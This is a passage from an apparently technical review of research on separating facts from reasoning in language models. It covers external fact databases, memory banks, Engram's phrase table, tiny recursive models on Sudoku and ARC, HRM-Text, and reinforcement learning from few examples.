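3. The program inserts a lookup into the text before each fact. Where an article gives Napoleon's birth date, the training text now has a query for the date, then the value from the database, then the article's own words.
4. Training skips the looked-up values when it computes the loss.

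If M is the set of tokens that make up the looked-up values, the loss is

loss = − sum over tokens t outside M of log p(token t | all earlier tokens)

Training therefore rewards the network for writing the query but not for predicting what the database returns, so the network learns when to look something up and what to look up. Training also rewards it for predicting the article's own words, but by then the date is already in the context and the network only has to copy it. A century has about 36,500 days, so predicting a birth date with no other information incurs a loss of about 15 bits, while copying one incurs almost none. If each of the 54.6 million values took 15 bits, storing them all would take about 410 million weights at the two bits per weight that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, which is more than Zhao and colleagues' largest model has.

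When the trained model writes a query, a program finds the closest match in the database and inserts the value. The model then continues from there.

Zhao and colleagues trained models with a database and ordinary models of the same sizes, from 124 to 382 million weights, on the same text. One of their tests was FactScore, which measures the share of claims in model-written biographies that a trusted source supports. The largest model with a database scored 31.9%, compared with 14.0% for the ordinary model of the same size and 34.0% for Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. With its database switched off, the largest model scored 12.8%, so nearly all of its advantage on this test came from the database.

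The separation was less complete on T-REx, a set of short statements with a missing word at the end. The model completed 58.1% correctly with the database and 38.5% without it, while the ordinary model completed 52.0%. Some of the missing words, such as a person's occupation, are easy to guess, but the model had probably also memorized some of the facts it was supposed to look up.

### Querying without words

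In the database of triples, a fact has to fit the pattern of entity, relation and value, and the model has to phrase its query closely enough to the way someone else phrased the entry. Co-LMLM, designed by Feldman and colleagues, removes both restrictions. Any stretch of text can be an entry, and the query is the list of numbers that makes up the network's internal state when it writes a marker that means "a fact goes here".

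Such a query has to learn to resemble the right entry. During annotation, a language model writes a question for each fact, such as "When was Napoleon born?". Training then pulls the internal state at the fact marker towards the state the network produces for that question, and pushes it away from the states for other questions in the same batch. If f is the first state and q₁, q₂ and so on are the questions' states, the probability that training tries to raise is

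exp(f · q₁ / τ) / sum over all questions k of exp(f · qₖ / τ)

where q₁ is the right question and τ is 0.07. With a value this small, a modest difference in similarity counts for a lot. A similarity of 0.8 to the right question and 0.5 to a wrong one gives odds of about 73 to 1. To build the store, a program runs the finished network over the annotated text and records its state at every fact marker, with the marked words as the value.

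Feldman and colleagues trained models with 135 and 360 million weights. On articles from the Simple English Wikipedia, the larger one had a perplexity of 10.5, compared with 14.0 for an ordinary model trained on the same text, a difference of about 0.4 bits per token. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. The measure slightly overstates performance because it marks where lookups belong, but the models ranked the same under a stricter version.

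The next table shows results for the 360-million-weight models after training on Wikipedia and 90 billion tokens of web text. The store held about 240 million entries from Wikipedia.

| Test | Ordinary model | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM with the store switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general quiz questions) | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| PopQA (questions about obscure subjects) | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
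| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |
| T-REx (completing statements) | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| FactScore (biographies) | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

On TriviaQA, the model with its store switched off answers about half as many questions correctly as an ordinary model, so much of the factual knowledge is no longer in the weights, but some remains. The PopQA column is less informative than it looks because an ordinary model this small has learned hardly anything about obscure people, so both models' answers without a store are probably guesses.

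Co-LMLM's SimpleQA score is similar to GPT-4o mini's and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's, which is remarkable for such a small network. But the comparison isn't like-for-like, because SimpleQA measures how well models answer without looking anything up, and Co-LMLM looks things up. A comparison with RAG is fairer. With Wikipedia passages in its prompt, the ordinary model did better than Co-LMLM on TriviaQA and T-REx and worse on PopQA and SimpleQA.

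### Deleting an entry

Both groups tested deletion with TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They trained a model on all the authors, removed the database entries for 5% of the material, and compared the result with a model that had never seen that 5%. The two models were indistinguishable on a statistical test, and the scores on everything else didn't fall. The usual method, which trains a network to forget, made other answers worse.

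This meets one of the conditions for separate weights, that someone can change the knowledge and get changed answers without changing the engine. But failing to find a difference doesn't prove that no trace is left, and the case is favourable because invented authors appear in only one place. Co-LMLM's store has an entry for every marked passage in its source text, so it could contain Napoleon's birth date dozens of times in different words. To correct a well-known fact, an editor would have to find every entry that states it.

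### Whether the smaller burden helped reasoning

Feldman and colleagues' results show no sign that Co-LMLM, which stores facts outside the main network, reasons better than an ordinary model of the same size. It should reason better if storing facts uses up weights that could otherwise do inference. On five multiple-choice tests of common sense and elementary science, Co-LMLM averaged 55.1% and the ordinary model 55.0%. When trained only on Wikipedia, Co-LMLM averaged 40.6% and the ordinary model 41.8%. Guessing would give 30.7%. Zhao and colleagues also found that their models performed about as well as ordinary ones.

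These tests can't settle the matter, because none of them involves a long argument or a calculation, and networks with 360 million weights are poor at both however they are trained. The tests do show that keeping facts out of the weights did little harm to what models this small can do.

### Banks of extra weights

Other designs move knowledge out of the main network but still store it as weights. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, a 2026 paper from Apple, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 groups by topic, then repeatedly split each group into 16 until they had four levels, with 65,536 groups at the lowest. Each group can have its own block of weights. Given a question, a program finds the matching group by making 16 comparisons at each level, loads the blocks along that path, and adds them to the main network for that question only.

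The main network learns from every document, while a block learns only from documents in its group. In an ordinary network, training on a rare fact changes the weights slightly, and training on thousands of unrelated documents then overwrites that change. A block for a narrow topic receives few updates, all from similar text, so it is more likely to retain the fact.

To check that the gains came from loading the right weights rather than just more weights, Pouransari and colleagues also trained one general-purpose block of the same size and used it for every question. They divided their tests into those that need specific knowledge and those that need only common knowledge. The common-knowledge tests, which include reading comprehension and working out what a pronoun refers to, are the closest the study comes to testing inference.

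| Main network | Weights loaded per question | Weights in the whole bank | Gain on specific knowledge | Gain on common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 18 million | 4.6 billion | 4.6 points | 0.8 points |
| 410 million | 50 million | 12.7 billion | 4.1 points | 0.6 points |
| 1.4 billion | 153 million | 21.1 billion | 3.6 points | 0.1 points |

The bank mostly improved recall of specific facts, with the largest gains on the rarest ones. For the elements mentioned least in its training text, the 1.4-billion-parameter model gave the correct atomic number 17% of the time without the bank and 83% of the time with it.

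The bank may also have left the main network freer for other things, but only one result suggests this. A 410-million-weight model trained with a bank, and tested with only the general-purpose block, scored 55.5% on common knowledge, compared with 53.2% for an ordinary model with the same amount of training. But the first model had 50 million more weights during the test and was trained in two stages instead of one. Pouransari and colleagues call the result preliminary and leave improving the main network's reasoning to later work.

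A bank of weights is harder to correct than a database. Blocking the best-matching sixteenth of the 410-million-weight model's bank reduced the model's accuracy on atomic numbers from 70% to 20%, so an operator can largely remove a topic. But an operator can't find a single fact in the bank, such as the atomic number of hafnium, and change it.

### Engram's table of phrases

DeepSeek's Engram stores the meanings of familiar phrases rather than whole facts. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe that a network spends several layers working out what such a phrase refers to, a result that a table could supply in one step. In one model that earlier researchers examined, the internal state at the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales" represented a country at first, then a royal title, and Diana herself only in the sixth layer.

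Engram's table has a list of numbers for short sequences of tokens. At each point in the text, a program takes the last two tokens and the last three, and a fixed formula turns each sequence into eight row numbers. The program reads those rows and joins them together. Since the formula is fixed, it can't take the rest of the text into account, and unrelated phrases sometimes land on the same row. The network therefore multiplies what it reads by a gate between 0 and 1:

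gate = σ(h · k / √d)

Here h is the network's current internal state and k is computed from the table's entry. Both are lists of d numbers that have been rescaled, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. If the entry doesn't fit the context, the gate is close to zero and the network ignores the entry.

The comparison is unusually careful. The baseline is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Both models have 26.7 billion weights and use 3.8 billion of them per token. They were trained on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order. The only change in how the weights are allocated is that Engram has 55 selectable experts instead of 72, which frees 5.7 billion weights for its table.

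| Test | Baseline | Engram | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (recalling obscure facts) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 0.2 |
| TriviaQA (recalling facts) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 1.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 3.0 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exam questions) | 58.0 | 62.7 | 4.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 58.4 | 60.6 | 2.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 2.4 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 3.0 |
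| BBH (a mixed set of hard reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 5.0 |

Cheng and colleagues stress that reasoning improved even more than knowledge. This is true when knowledge is measured by plain recall, since every reasoning test in the table improved by more than TriviaQA or PopQA. It is less clear when knowledge is measured by exam questions, since the five general exams improved by 3.4 points on average and the seven tests of code and mathematics by 2.0. Overall, reasoning seems to have improved about as much as knowledge, which is still surprising for something that looks like a memory.

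They attribute the better reasoning scores to the table making the network effectively deeper. If the early layers no longer have to assemble familiar phrases, they can start on the rest of the problem sooner. Two measurements support this. Engram's early layers are closer to its final prediction than the baseline's are, and the internal states in its fifth layer most resemble those in about the twelfth layer of the baseline. A single table also worked best early in the network, in the second layer. This is good evidence that the network makes progress in earlier layers, but it doesn't prove that the extra depth improved the reasoning scores, because the table also helped the model find information in long texts, which many tasks require.

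Cheng and colleagues then switched off the table in the trained model. The model kept between 29% and 44% of its scores on factual tests and between 81% and 93% on reading comprehension, where the facts are in the text. This is a much sharper division than Merullo and colleagues found when they removed low-curvature weights from an ordinary model. However, the network had never run without its table, so some of the damage may be disrupted processing rather than lost facts. The baseline, which has no table, scored only 1.9 points below Engram on TriviaQA, so most of what the table holds is knowledge that the model's experts would otherwise have stored.

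A table can't replace the experts, either. In smaller versions, prediction was best when 75% to 80% of the spare weights went to experts and the rest to the table, and shifting the split either way made it worse. The table also contains more than facts, since the gate opens for "By the way" as well as for names such as "Alexander the Great". Engram separates what a network can look up using a few words from what it has to compute, and both categories include some knowledge.

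*FactorEngram* (2026) builds on the design by letting phrases share parts of their entries, and reports better overall results than Engram in models with 340 million and 1 billion weights. *User as Engram* (2026) also builds on it, storing each user's personal facts as small edits to the entries and using a single shared model to reason about them. It reports that every method that recalled a user's facts almost perfectly, including its own, became worse at reasoning over them. Recalling a fact is evidently different from being able to use it, and most tests of outside stores measure only recall.

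### A second network as the memory

A kNN language model's store is enormous and slow to search. MLP Memory (2025) and Memory Decoder avoid the search by training a network to imitate its results. Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Decoder at Scale*, did this with a standard collection of 207 billion tokens. For every position in the text, they found the most similar contexts elsewhere in the collection and recorded which tokens came next. A memory network then learned to predict those records as well as the text itself. At run time there is nothing to fetch. The main model and the memory read the same text side by side, and a program mixes their predictions:

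p(next token) = (1 − α) × p(main model) + α × p(memory)

If the main model gives "1911" a probability of 0.2, the memory gives it 0.8, and α is 0.5, the mixture gives it 0.5.

Wei and colleagues added a memory of 6.9 billion weights to Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million weights, without changing the main model. Its average score over 17 tests rose from 29.86 to 37.34, slightly above the 37.24 of Pythia-12B, which has 12 billion weights. Scores rose most on tests that depend heavily on knowledge. Wei and colleagues conclude that enlarging the memory is more efficient than enlarging the main model.

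This is weak evidence for a separate memory, because the memory is itself a language model. It started as a copy of Pythia-6.9B, with all of that model's knowledge and any ability it had to reason, and was then trained on another 300 billion tokens. Most of the combined system's inference may well happen in the memory. A more informative comparison would be with Pythia-6.9B after the same additional training, without a main model.

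MemSinks, which Gaurav Ghosal and colleagues presented in 2025, separates memorisation within a single network instead of storing facts outside it. It reserves a share of the units in each layer, for example 30%, for memorising. According to Pouransari and colleagues, the aim is to discard these units after training to improve privacy and generalisation. This deletes the facts stored in them, so the method produces a cleaner core but no editable knowledge base.

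### Who decides what counts as a fact

All of these designs keep much of their knowledge in the main network, and limited memory models do so by design. Zhao and colleagues move out only particular facts, such as the date and place of Napoleon's birth, and leave in the knowledge that he had a mother and was born somewhere. Such general knowledge is useful in many contexts and would be hard to write as database entries. But Bengio's world model consists largely of general rules, such as how diseases cause symptoms, and limited memory models leave those rules in the same weights as the inference.

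The boundary also depends on what marks the facts. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o and Feldman and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro, in each case with smaller models copying its judgement. When Feldman and colleagues had another language model check 790 of Co-LMLM's annotations, 76% were fully correct. The annotators missed only 19 of 723 facts, but they also marked many things that weren't facts, and some of their questions revealed information from later in the document. The network may memorise any fact the annotators miss. In the designs that store weights, no facts are marked, and the division depends on how documents cluster or which phrases recur.

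A model must also look things up at the right times. Feldman and colleagues examined 100 of Co-LMLM's answers to questions about obscure subjects and found 45 errors. In 32 of them the store returned the wrong entry, in 12 the model never made the right query, and in one it had the right fact but failed to use it. Across the full set of questions, forcing a lookup before every answer corrected 101 wrong answers but made 63 correct ones wrong.

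These questions each concerned a single fact, so it was obvious what to look up, but often it isn't. Suppose someone asks for a breakfast menu and mentions that they take simvastatin, a drug for high cholesterol. Grapefruit can raise the amount of the drug in the blood to a dangerous level. A database could easily hold that fact, but the model will look it up only if its weights already connect medicines with food. The Explainer in Bengio's 2026 design has the same difficulty, since it needs enough knowledge of gardens to propose a sprinkler. Questions with several steps are harder still, because each lookup depends on the model having identified the previous one, and Zhao and colleagues put such questions outside the scope of their design.

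Scale is another reason for caution. The largest of these trained models is a version of Engram with 39.5 billion weights, including 18.5 billion in its table, and it uses 3.8 billion weights per token. Cheng and colleagues also attached a table of 100 billion weights to a smaller model, but only to measure speed, which fell by less than 3%. The largest model trained from scratch with a store that people can read and edit is Zhao and colleagues', which has 382 million weights. It is therefore unknown whether a readable store would help or hurt a model that can do difficult mathematics.

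Finally, an outside store can hold more than facts. Some of Apple's groups of web documents are presumably about algebra or programming, and a block trained on those would learn methods as well as facts. Wei and colleagues trained a memory on worked biology tasks, and it raised Qwen3-14B's score by 18 points on a test made from the same collection of tasks. On finance, where the memory learned mostly from books and other financial text, the gain was 3 points. The biology memory had probably learned how to do the tasks as well as facts about biology. A readable store could likewise hold written procedures, such as the steps for finding the slope of a line, which a model would look up and follow. The procedures would then be as easy to correct as a date. But emptying the store would also remove some of the system's ability to reason, so where something is stored doesn't by itself show whether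 it is knowledge or inference.

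## How little data and how few parameters learned reasoning needs

If a database can hold the facts, the network that uses it might be small and learn from far less text. Small networks can now solve hard puzzles and school mathematics after modest training. But such a result shows reasoning without much knowledge only if the network didn't get the knowledge elsewhere, such as from earlier training or from examples written by a larger model.

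### The cognitive core

In a July 2024 post that Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Karpathy argued that language models are so large because developers train them to memorise the internet. He wrote that it is hard to do better because demonstrations of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training data. He proposed having large models rewrite that data, so that each generation of models produces cleaner training text for the next. Eventually, even a model as small as GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion weights, could be strong by the standards of 2024, though it might lack some knowledge of chemistry.

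In June 2025 he described the goal as a "cognitive core", which *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* quotes as "a few billion param model that maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability". (*A Technique of Pure Reason* had proposed much the same thing a few weeks earlier.)

In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy argued that people are bad at memorising, which forces them to look for patterns. A language model can recite a random string after training on it once or twice, so it depends less on finding patterns, and Karpathy thinks this memorised material makes it worse at tasks unlike anything on the internet. He guessed that in 20 years a model with a billion weights could hold a productive conversation. It would have to look up many facts, but it would detect when it lacked them.

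The main objection is that reasoning may depend on a lot of background knowledge. Sean Goedecke, in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, points out that people learn a technique from concrete examples and only later apply it more widely. If a model learns the same way, removing its knowledge of the examples might remove the technique too. He adds that larger models seem to form broader concepts, such as "animal" as well as "dog", which good reasoning may need. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, predicts that the cognitive core hypothesis is wrong. He says a version of himself who was equally clever but knew far less would in practice be "kind of dumb", and he doubts that knowledge gets in the way of thinking at all.

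Karpathy had already conceded part of this. He told Patel that a model that looked up everything couldn't think in its head, so the core needs a basic curriculum and can do without esoteric facts only. This is sensible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because nobody has specified what the curriculum contains. What counts as basic also depends on the person, since a pharmacist would include the link between simvastatin and grapefruit and most people would not.

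The rapid improvement of small models doesn't settle the matter either. Goedecke notes that GPT-3, with about 175 billion weights, scored around 44% on the MMLU exams, while a Gemma model 58 times smaller scores around 65%. But many MMLU questions test factual knowledge, so the higher score doesn't show that the smaller model gave up knowledge to reason better.

### Learning to reason from rewards

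*General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (Han, Pari and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to build something like a cognitive core. A network would start from random weights and learn synthetic tasks by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards successful attempts instead of supplying text to imitate. The facts would go in an external memory.

They first tested whether existing models could apply familiar algorithms in unfamiliar programming languages. One language has only eight commands, which act on a tape of memory cells. The other, Befunge, lays out code on a grid and can run it in any direction. The prompt gave each language's full rules and some worked examples. OpenAI's o1 wrote correct programs to print two-letter words in the eight-command language 64% to 71% of the time, while the other five models never exceeded 13%. No model sorted a list of five items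 more than 1% of the time. In Befunge, most models could print words after a few examples, but almost none of their programs for factorials or Fibonacci numbers worked.

These models could all sort a list in Python, so their programming skill depended heavily on the language. This is entanglement in the procedure, but the test also measures how awkward the languages are, and it is hard to tell how much of the failure this explains without a human comparison. The models also date from 2024, and both o1's lead and GPT-6 Astra's success in unfamiliar games suggest that further training can reduce the problem.

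A second experiment used Go on a 9 × 9 board. One program was trained from scratch with reinforcement learning. Others first learned to imitate games by the top 100 human players, then continued with reinforcement learning under a penalty for straying too far from how they played after imitation. The program trained from scratch won every game against one trained only by imitation, 66% of games against one with a mild penalty, and 92% against one with a stricter penalty.

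The penalty is realistic, since developers often use one to stop language models from drifting into nonsense that happens to earn rewards. But the result may be due more to the penalty than to imitation. Han and colleagues expect that without the penalty, and with unlimited training, the two kinds of program would eventually play equally well.

They also fine-tuned Qwen 1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, to find which of four vectors is at right angles to a given one. Two vectors are at right angles if multiplying their matching entries and adding the results gives zero. For example, [−2, −1, 0] and [0, 0, 2] are at right angles because the sum is 0 + 0 + 0.

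| Training | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 88% | 89% |
| Imitating answers, then reinforcement learning | 100% | 80% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 94% | 93% |

Training on bare answers taught the model to skip the intermediate steps, which left reinforcement learning with no steps to improve. This is decent evidence that answers without intermediate steps are bad training data, but weak evidence for starting from scratch, because the model had already been trained on a great deal of text and scored 89% before the experiment.

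Han and colleagues also propose a system that goes well beyond these tests, but they haven't built it. A model that tries random words will almost never earn a reward, because a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens allows about 10^46 possible ten-token answers, compared with 10^10 with only ten symbols. They would therefore start with tasks that use few symbols, then keep the network's middle layers and adapt the rest to language. The network would process only a little text at a time and learn when to read from and write to its memory. They list some suggestive results from other research, but acknowledge that badly chosen synthetic tasks might not transfer to language.

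They also grant that an agent facing the same task repeatedly may do better to store the result of its reasoning as knowledge. They want a system that can separate knowledge from reasoning when it needs to.

### Networks with a few million weights

Some very small networks learn from scratch, without any text. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence released in June 2025, has 27 million weights in two networks that pass information back and forth. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplifies it to the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a single two-layer network with about 7 million weights.

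TRM works on the question x, its current answer y, and a scratchpad z, which is a set of numbers with no fixed meaning.

1. The network updates z six times, each time using x, y and the current z.
2. It then uses z to update y.
3. It repeats this cycle three times, which completes one improvement step.
4. It carries y and z into the next step, for up to 16 steps.

At full length, that is 336 passes through the two-layer network, or 672 layers of computation. During training, a program compares the network's answer with the correct one after every improvement step, so the network learns to improve whatever answer it currently has.

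TRM learned from 1,000 very hard Sudoku puzzles, each shuffled in 1,000 ways that preserve the rules. It then solved 87.4% of 423,000 new ones, compared with 55.0% for HRM. Deepening the network to four layers, with about the same amount of computation, lowered accuracy to 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that the larger network overfits the small dataset but has no theory to confirm it.

Bengio's view that inference engines should be large assumes unlimited generated examples, so this result may not contradict it. The experiment limited the number of Sudoku puzzles, but a program can generate as many as needed, and a larger network might outperform a smaller one without that limit.

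Each of these networks learns a single kind of puzzle. The design that did best at Sudoku solved none of the mazes in another test, while a version with a different internal structure solved 85.3% of them.

TRM attracted the most attention for its results on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which are earlier benchmarks and quite different from the games of ARC-AGI-3. Each puzzle in them gives two or three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that TRM won first place among the competition's papers.

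| System | Weights | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network that answers directly | 27 million | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not public | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| A purpose-built system using Grok 4 | Not public | 79.6% | 29.4% |

### Where HRM's gains came from

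In August 2025, ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, tested HRM on puzzles that its developers couldn't have seen. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports scores of 32% on ARC-AGI-1, which it calls impressive for such a small model, and 2% on ARC-AGI-2.

HRM's two-network hierarchy mattered little. An ordinary network of the same size came within about 5 percentage points. Repeatedly refining the answer mattered much more. Allowing one refinement during training added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Much of this benefit came from training. When limited to one pass at test time, a network trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than a network trained with only one pass.

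The most important finding was that HRM receives only the new grid and an identification code, not the puzzle's example pairs. During training, it has to learn which transformation goes with each code, so its training data includes the example pairs from the test puzzles. This isn't cheating, since the answers to the test grids stay hidden, but HRM can't be used on a new puzzle without more training.

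HRM still scored 31%, down from 41%, when ARC Prize trained it on only the 400 puzzles in the public test set and left out 560 others. So most of its success came from working out each test puzzle during training rather than from a general skill learned on other puzzles. ARC Prize compares this to writing a small program for each puzzle into the network's weights.

*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) found the same dependence in a published version of TRM. The model solved 40% of puzzles with the correct codes and none with blank or random codes. The 40% also relied on voting across 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, while a single attempt scored 29.25%. Refinement at test time added little, raising accuracy from 38.25% after the first step to 40.5% at the end.

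Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that each code may retrieve a stored program, which the rest of the network then runs, but they haven't examined TRM's internal values to check. If they're right, TRM would have a kind of internal knowledge base with a shared engine. It would still differ from a general engine that takes a new rule as input, because someone has to train each new code.

These networks show that a few million weights can carry out long calculations, and that learning to do so requires no knowledge of the world beyond the puzzles. But they can't use language or accept a fact in a prompt, so they are far from being a core that could reason about whatever a database returned.

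### HRM-Text

Sapient Intelligence extended the design to language in May 2026. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1 billion weights on 40 billion different tokens, some of them repeated. Training took 46 hours on 16 processors and cost about $1,500. Other models in the comparison below trained on 6 trillion to 36 trillion tokens.

| Model | Weights | MATH | GSM8K | MMLU |
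|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM-Text | 1 billion | 56.2% | 84.5% | 60.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 48.0% | 77.7% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 2 billion | 34.2% | 53.0% | 64.5% |
| OLMo 3 | 7 billion | 40.0% | 75.5% | 65.8% |

HRM-Text leads on the two mathematics tests, MATH and GSM8K, but not on MMLU, where broad knowledge matters more. Wang and colleagues see this as a step towards separating reasoning from factual knowledge, and they suggest attaching an external knowledge store such as Engram's table.

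The training data makes this reading much less secure. HRM-Text learned from instructions paired with responses, rather than from ordinary web pages, and it was trained to predict only the responses. Larger models wrote many of the responses. Llama 3.1 405B wrote the solutions in OpenMathInstruct 2, one of the mathematics collections, starting from the practice problems that accompany MATH and GSM8K. Two other collections consist mostly of answers by DeepSeek-R1, from which Wang and colleagues removed the long reasoning. Another source is a rewritten version of Wikipedia. The data also include human writing, such as older collections of questions that developers had converted into instructions. Programs generated some of the mathematics and Sudoku puzzles.

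The figure of 40 billion therefore excludes the data used to train the teacher models. Patel puts the training data for Llama 3 at 15 trillion tokens, which is 375 times as much. HRM-Text's training data also included many problems modelled on those in the tests. This is a legitimate way to train a model, but it makes the comparison with models trained on general text less informative.

Wang and colleagues trained an ordinary network of the same size on the same data with the same amount of computation, which helps show how much the data contributed.

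| Network and training | MATH | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, predicting questions and responses | 35.4% | 48.4% | 40.6% |
| Ordinary, predicting responses and reading the whole question at once | 48.4% | 75.1% | 53.2% |
| HRM-Text, trained the same way as the row above | 56.2% | 84.5% | 60.7% |

With suitable training, the ordinary network matches Llama 3.2 on MATH, so the repeated passes through HRM's networks explain only part of the result. Those passes added 7.8 points on MATH and 7.6 on MMLU. If the new design specifically helped reasoning, we would expect the MATH gain to exceed the MMLU gain by more than 0.2 points.

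Wang and colleagues checked whether test questions had leaked into the training data by looking for shared sequences of 13 or 20 tokens. They found a significant effect on only one benchmark, the reading test DROP, and the model still scored 81.1% on the DROP questions without overlaps. This check can miss a question that a larger model has reworded. The developers produced both the check and the benchmark scores, but they have released the code and weights for others to test. Sapient Intelligence's *HRM-Text-1B*, the page that accompanies the weights, describes the model as an early checkpoint and not a chat assistant.

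### Starting with brackets and grids

Training data without any facts avoids the problem of what a teacher model was trained on. Several groups have tried briefly training a language model on such data before training it on ordinary text.

One source of data is strings of nested brackets, such as ([]{()}). To predict which bracket can close next, a network has to track every bracket still open. Sentences require similar tracking. In "the keys that the man in the red coat lost are here", the verb "are" has to match "keys", nine words before it.

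Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, trained a model with 1 billion weights on formal languages of this kind and then on about 1.6 billion tokens of English. It needed 33% fewer tokens in total to reach the same loss as an ordinary model, and it did better on tests of grammar. Languages with nested dependencies helped more than others, which suggests that the model learned something specific from them and didn't just benefit from extra training.

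*Procedural Pretraining* reports larger savings. Its models, which had up to 1.3 billion weights, were first trained on abstract data that made up as little as 0.1% of their training data. They then matched the loss of ordinarily trained models with 55% of the usual amount of web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics.

Three members of Han's group, with Dan Lee, tried richer patterns in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026). Cellular automata are grids whose cells change step by step according to a rule, as in the Game of Life. Here a small random network supplies the rule, so each new network produces different behaviour. The language model has to infer the rule from the steps it has seen. Training first on 164 million tokens of these grids improved later language modelling by up to 6% and made the later training up to 1.6 times as fast. It helped more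 than preliminary training on 1.6 billion tokens of web text. Results on some mathematics and coding tests also improved.

This is the clearest evidence that part of what a language model learns from text doesn't depend on the text's facts. The useful part is a way of finding patterns in whatever data come next, which is also what TabPFN learns from invented tables.

The savings are still modest, since a model needs at least 55% of the usual text. Most of these experiments also measure how well a model predicts text, which combines knowledge and inference. The models are small and train on billions of tokens at most. An early advantage might shrink over trillions of tokens, since a model would eventually learn the same skills from ordinary text. None of these experiments tests whether a network could reason in language without having absorbed the facts in natural text.

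### Reinforcement learning with one example

Reinforcement learning seems to need even less data. In the usual method, a language model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single mathematics problem. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on more than a thousand problems gave the same result.

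*Absolute Zero* (2025) uses no outside problems. Instead, a language model writes programming puzzles, such as predicting a program's output or finding an input that produces a given output, and then tries to solve them. Running the code shows whether a solution is right. The reward for writing a puzzle is 1 − s, where s is the fraction of attempts in which the model solves it, except that a puzzle it never solves earns 0. A puzzle solved a quarter of the time earns 0.75 and one solved every time earns 0, so the model learns to write puzzles that are difficult but possible. This training improved a 7-billion-weight coding model by an average of 10.2 points across coding and mathematics tests.

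The number of trained parameters can also be tiny. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), John Morris and colleagues report that a Qwen2.5 model reached 91% on GSM8K after reinforcement learning adjusted only 13 parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up 208 bits, about as much as 26 typed characters.

Twenty-six characters are too few to describe how to solve school mathematics, so nearly all of the ability must have been in the model's other 8 billion or so weights before this training began. The 13 numbers made the model use that ability more reliably. The same explanation fits the result from training on a single example. A later version of that paper estimates that 29 of the 37.6 points gained on MATH500 came from correcting how the model formatted its answers, and only 8.6 from other improvements.

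Absolute Zero's results also depended on the starting model. The gain was 5.7 points for the model with 3 billion weights, 10.2 for the one with 7 billion and 13.2 for the one with 14 billion. All three had already been trained on large amounts of code and text, so "zero data" describes only the last stage of their training.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Letting a model try a problem many times is one way to find out what it could already do. A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has a better than 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the 2% to 90%, the model becomes far more useful without having learned to solve anything new.

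Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more problems when given enough attempts. Training had therefore made some solutions more likely but narrowed the range the models would try. Lucky guesses could inflate the original models' results, especially when the answer is a whole number, but when Yue and colleagues read some of the successful solutions to hard problems, they found valid reasoning in most of them.

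*Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its MATH500 score still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points from rewarding correct answers. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, but they seem to have strengthened the model's existing habit of reasoning by writing out code. Models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo, often gained nothing from random rewards.

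The starting model may also have known some of the test. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 question, and it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time. It did so for none of the problems in a set published after its release. Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have read, and on those only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

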